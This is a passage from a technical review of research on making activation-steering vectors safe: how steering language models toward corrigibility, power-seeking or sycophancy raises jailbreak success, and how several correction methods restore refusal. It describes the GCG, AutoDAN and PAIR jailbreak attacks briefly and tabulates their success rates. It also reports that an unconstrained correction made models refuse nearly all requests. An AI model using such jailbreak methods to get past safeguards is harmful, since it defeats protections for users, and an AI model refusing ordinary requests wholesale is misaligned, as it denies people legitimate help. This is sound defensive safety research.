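For example, take v = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, −0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so the formula subtracts (0.36, −0.48) and leaves (0.64, 0.48). This has length 0.8, and rescaling it to length 1 gives v* = (0.8, 0.6).

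Gradient descent adjusts only r, and the model and v stay fixed. Training has three aims, each with its own loss:

- On harmful prompts, the model should be at least as likely to refuse as it was without steering.
- On prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, its output should stay close to what the original vector produces.
- On harmless prompts that look harmful, it should not become more likely to refuse than it was without steering.

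The loss for the intended behaviour is the ordinary KL divergence over all tokens. The two refusal losses use the same formula but sum only over a short list of tokens common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Suppose the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 after a harmful request. If the corrected vector lowers this to 0.3, the token adds 0.6 × log(0.6/0.3) = 0.42 to the loss. If it raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds −0.17. A partial sum can be negative, so training can lower the loss further by making the model refuse more than it originally did.

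The total loss is

refusal loss + μ × (effect loss − ε) + ν × (false-refusal loss)

where ε is the change in the intended behaviour that the developer will tolerate. The tolerance for new false refusals is zero. The weights μ and ν change during training, which saves the developer from having to find the right balance by hand. After each step, a weight rises if its loss is above the limit and falls if it is below. For Qwen2.5 7B, ε was 0.003, μ started at 0.4 and its step size was 0.25. If the effect loss were 0.043, μ would rise by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. This procedure, known as primal-dual optimisation, is not guaranteed to find the best r or to meet the limits exactly.

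Li and Kasneci checked whether both limits were necessary by training without them on Llama 3.1 8B. The vector in this test steered towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The table shows changes from the unsteered model.

| Vector | Attack success (points) | Corrigibility score (0–10) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.7 | −1.8 |
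| Corrected, both limits | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Corrected, no false-refusal limit | +0.2 | +1.5 | +13.2 |
| Corrected, no effect limit | −0.7 | −1.3 | +9.8 |
| Corrected, neither limit | −0.7 | −4.2 | +50.4 |

Without the limits, the easiest way to restore safety was to make the model refuse nearly everything. A test that used only harmful prompts would have ranked that version best.

### Results on three models

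The main experiment tested steering vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness (here, confidence in being a capable text model) on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. Li and Kasneci chose these behaviours because they respond most reliably to steering. They gave the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench in plain wording, in three fixed jailbreak templates and under three automated attacks. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded at a steering strength of 1. Each mean covers all 21 combinations of the three behaviours and seven request forms, and each worst case is the highest of the 21 percentages.

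| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B, mean | Worst | Qwen2.5 14B, mean | Worst | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped noticeably only on Qwen2.5 14B, where it undid just under half of the average increase. Removing the learned direction brought the average below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and to within 1 point of it on Llama. It also helped a lot in the worst cases, which matter most to developers who expect attackers to seek out the weakest point.

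Training for the corrected vector used plain requests and the three templates, but none of the automated attacks. GCG appends an optimised string of characters to the request, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the change in attack success relative to the unsteered model, in points, before and after the correction.

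| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | +5.6 → −10.5 | +16.9 → +0.7 | +12.4 → +1.9 |
| AutoDAN | +16.2 → −19.2 | +36.7 → +2.5 | +14.3 → +0.1 |
| PAIR | +5.5 → +1.4 | +8.0 → +2.1 | +8.2 → +1.5 |

(Some averages for Qwen2.5 7B differ from the paper's own results for the separate behaviours, by up to 8 points for one of the templates. The direction of the change is the same in both.)

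The correction therefore generalised to attacks of a different kind, unlike the edits in Goyal and Daumé's study. However, Li and Kasneci do not say whether they reran the attack searches on the corrected model. If they reused attacks built for another version, the results show that the corrected model resists existing attacks, but not that it would resist new ones adapted to the correction.

The correction also worked at strengths outside the training range. Li and Kasneci trained at strengths of up to 0.5 in either direction and tested at up to 1.5. Averaged over the three behaviours, attack success was never more than 4.6 points above the unsteered level. But with the corrigibility vector at a strength of 1.5, attack success on Llama 3.1 8B remained 5 to 12.5 points above the unsteered level for six of the seven forms of request. The original vector had raised it much more, by 28 to 52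 points on the same six.

### What the correction costs

The corrected vectors kept most of their intended effect. A language model scored the target behaviour in open-ended answers, and the corrected vectors produced on average 105% of the original change on Qwen2.5 7B, 113% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on Qwen2.5 14B. On the 14B model, the figure fell to about 75% when the vectors steered towards the behaviour instead of away from it. Tightening the limit ε preserves more of the effect but restores less safety.

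False refusals hardly changed on ordinary instructions. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the corrected vectors raised them by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original vectors at a strength of 1 had reduced false refusals by 2.4 to 5.6 points, and the correction removed most of this reduction. This was harmless here because the vectors weren't designed to reduce false refusals. If they had been, the correction would have removed part of the intended effect, unless the effect loss preserved it.

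The correction did not repair damage that its losses do not cover. The original vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 to 6.8 points at a strength of 1, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2.

A developer also has to repeat the training for every vector, which took about 90 minutes on one high-end GPU for the smaller models. Li and Kasneci tried to avoid this by averaging the directions learned for the three main behaviours and removing the average from a new vector for sycophancy. On Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

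### Did the vectors contain a separate harmful part?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the reduction in safety comes from a separable part of the steering vector. They point out that removing one direction was enough, and that removing two, four or eight did not improve the balance between safety and the intended effect.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a suitable r can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90° away. For a target t, the suitable r lies along the part of v that is orthogonal to t. Subtracting the component along r leaves only the part of v along t, and the formula then restores the original length, which gives t. Training can therefore search this whole range of vectors, and removing more directions does not extend it. The experiments show that a safer vector with nearly the same effect exists nearby, which is useful to a developer, but not that the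 original vector was the sum of a useful part and a harmful one.

The correction can add a component that the original vector lacked. In the example above, v = (1, 0) became (0.8, 0.6). If the second number measured refusal, the original vector would not have affected refusal, but the corrected one would strengthen it. This may be why attack success often fell below the unsteered level. It cannot be the whole reason, because attack success also fell on both Qwen models when Li and Kasneci applied the corrected vectors with a negative strength, which would make such a component weaken refusal. Perhaps some jailbreaks are so fragile that they fail when the hidden states are moved in either direction.

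### The difference from partial orthogonalisation

Both methods subtract one vector's component along another before editing the hidden states, but they use the operation differently.

| | Partial orthogonalisation | Li and Kasneci's method |
|---|---|---|
| Vector to correct | False-refusal vector | Any steering vector |
| Direction projected out of it | True-refusal vector | Direction r |
| Source of that direction | Estimated from average hidden states | Learned from the model's output |
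| Share subtracted | A fraction λ | All of it |
| Final edit | Ablate the corrected vector | Add the corrected vector |
| Jailbreaks used to find the direction | None | Three templates |

In partial orthogonalisation, the developer measures the direction to protect, and setting λ to 1 guarantees that the edit does not affect it. Li and Kasneci instead specify the behaviour to protect and let training find a direction that protects it. This gives no geometric guarantee, and the result depends on whether the training prompts represent the attacks the model will face.

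The inclusion of jailbreaks in training may explain much of the improvement in robustness, and partial orthogonalisation has not had the same advantage.

### OPIUM: matching safer hidden states

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, also search for a new vector of the same length, but compare hidden states instead of output probabilities. They start from the original steering vector and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the sum of two squared distances, measured a few layers after the edit:

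- on prompts where steering is useful, the distance from the hidden state that the original vector produces
- on harmful prompts, the distance from the hidden state of the unsteered model

A weight on the second distance sets how much safety counts. The method needed only 32 prompts of each kind and a few minutes of computation.

Aravindan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering Qwen towards corrigibility raised attack success, the share of harmful requests that succeeded, from 28.7% to 45.0%. They report that the new vectors brought attack success below the unsteered level in every case while keeping the intended effect. For Qwen, however, this depended on the layer at which they compared the hidden states. Attack success was 28.4% at layer 22 and 26.6% at layer 24, but 32.2% at layer 26 and 34.1% at the final layer. With 320 requests, 28.4% is only one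 successful attack fewer than with the unsteered model. The Llama results were more convincing, with attack success below the unsteered 25.6% at every layer they tried. The researchers say they have no principled way to choose the layer.

The same method can make a refusal vector more selective. Here, the hidden states should match those of the refusal-steered model on harmful prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmless ones.

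| Model | Vector | Harmless prompts answered in full (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 56.3 | 32.5 |
| | Refusal | 38.4 | 14.1 |
| | OPIUM | 61.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.7 | 25.3 |
| | Refusal | 39.0 | 15.3 |
| | OPIUM | 41.0 | 20.3 |

On Qwen, the new vector removed the false refusals but lost almost three-quarters of the safety gain. On Llama, it lost half of the safety gain and recovered less than half of the lost helpfulness.

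Matching a reference model can also conflict with the purpose of steering. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes a model answer in another language. Refusals should then be in that language too, but matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts would make them more likely to be in English.

All of the harmful requests in these tests were in plain wording, so the results do not show whether OPIUM preserves resistance to jailbreaks.

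### AlphaSteer: leaving harmless prompts alone

Instead of a fixed vector, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use an edit that depends on the hidden state:

new hidden state = h + α × MPh

P projects h onto the null space of a sample of harmless hidden states, which is the set of directions along which those states have no component. Ph is zero for a harmless state in the sample, so the edit leaves that state unchanged. The matrix M maps what remains of a harmful state to a refusal vector. A form of linear regression gives M directly, without gradient descent.

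Suppose all the harmless states have 0 as their third number, as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) do. P then keeps only the third number. A harmful state (2, 2, 4) becomes (0, 0, 4), and M can map this to the refusal vector. If the state for a new kind of harmless prompt had 1 as its third number, the edit would add a quarter of the refusal vector, so the protection depends on how well the sample represents other harmless prompts. Real hidden states vary at least slightly in almost every direction, and Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none. The edit on harmless prompts is therefore small but not zero.

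AlphaSteer was tested on seven kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that each model resisted, followed by its average score on four tests of usefulness: instruction following, two sets of mathematics problems and XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector added to every prompt | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
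| Wang and colleagues' correction | 82.8 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 42.1 / 59.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer provided most of the protection of a refusal vector with almost none of the damage. The comparison with Wang and colleagues is weak evidence of how well partial orthogonalisation reduces false refusals. Sheng and colleagues describe that baseline as adding a refusal vector to every prompt after subtracting its false-refusal component, whereas Wang and colleagues' main method ablates a vector.

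These results are also relevant to why edits weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests lie close to harmless ones along the two directions of greatest variation. AlphaSteer uses the directions in which harmless prompts vary least, and it separated the two groups well enough for the model to refuse one and answer the other. So the hidden states contain a difference that an edit could use. That difference could partly reflect the unusual wording of jailbreak templates instead of the harm in the request, and the main results are not broken down by whether an attack resembles the fitting data or is new.

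*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a method that sets the strength of an edit separately for each token. It reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models, with AlphaSteer doing particularly badly on Qwen2.5 7B. This comparison comes from the paper proposing the newer method, just as Sheng and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods came from the paper proposing AlphaSteer. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models.

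### Splitting a vector into concepts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to find out what a steering vector contains before changing it. They pair each hidden state from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples and subtract the negative from the positive. They then train a small sparse autoencoder to reproduce each difference by combining about four of 16 learned directions. To label a direction, they steer the model with it and ask another language model how the answers changed.

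They applied this to a vector pointing from safe responses towards unsafe ones. Its components represented cyberattacks, explosives and manipulation, but also a tendency to call the request illegal or withhold details. The "unsafe" vector therefore contained some refusal, probably because many responses on dangerous subjects include warnings. The researchers subtracted the component along one refusal direction and measured how harmful and useful the model's answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

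| Model and layer | No steering | Unsafe vector | Refusal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Hiramatsu and colleagues subtract a direction in the same way as Li and Kasneci, but choose it by its label instead of training it. The subtraction had a large effect in only one of the four cases, where it made the model more harmful. They suggest that developers could instead use the decomposition to leave unwanted concepts out of an edit, but say they have not evaluated this.

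Unlike a learned correction, this approach would let a developer see what they were removing. For now, the labels rely entirely on language models' judgement, and no human has checked them. The directions also change with the training sample, the random starting point and the number of directions requested. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

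### Could these corrections work for ReFT?

ReFT-r1 steers with a fixed vector, so a developer could apply Li and Kasneci's method or OPIUM to it without changing the formulas. To reduce false refusals safely, the developer would use harmless prompts that look harmful to define the intended effect, and jailbroken requests to define what must not change. If no vector met both conditions, that would be evidence that the two behaviours are hard to separate with a fixed vector at that layer.

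LoReFT has no fixed vector to correct, but a developer could add the refusal losses to its training. AlphaSteer's constraint would suit DiReFT, whose edit W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) has a similar form. Replacing W₁h + b with W₁Ph, where P now projects onto the null space of harmful hidden states, would make the edit nearly zero on harmful requests like those in the sample. However, the projection might also remove much of the information needed to recognise harmless prompts that look harmful.
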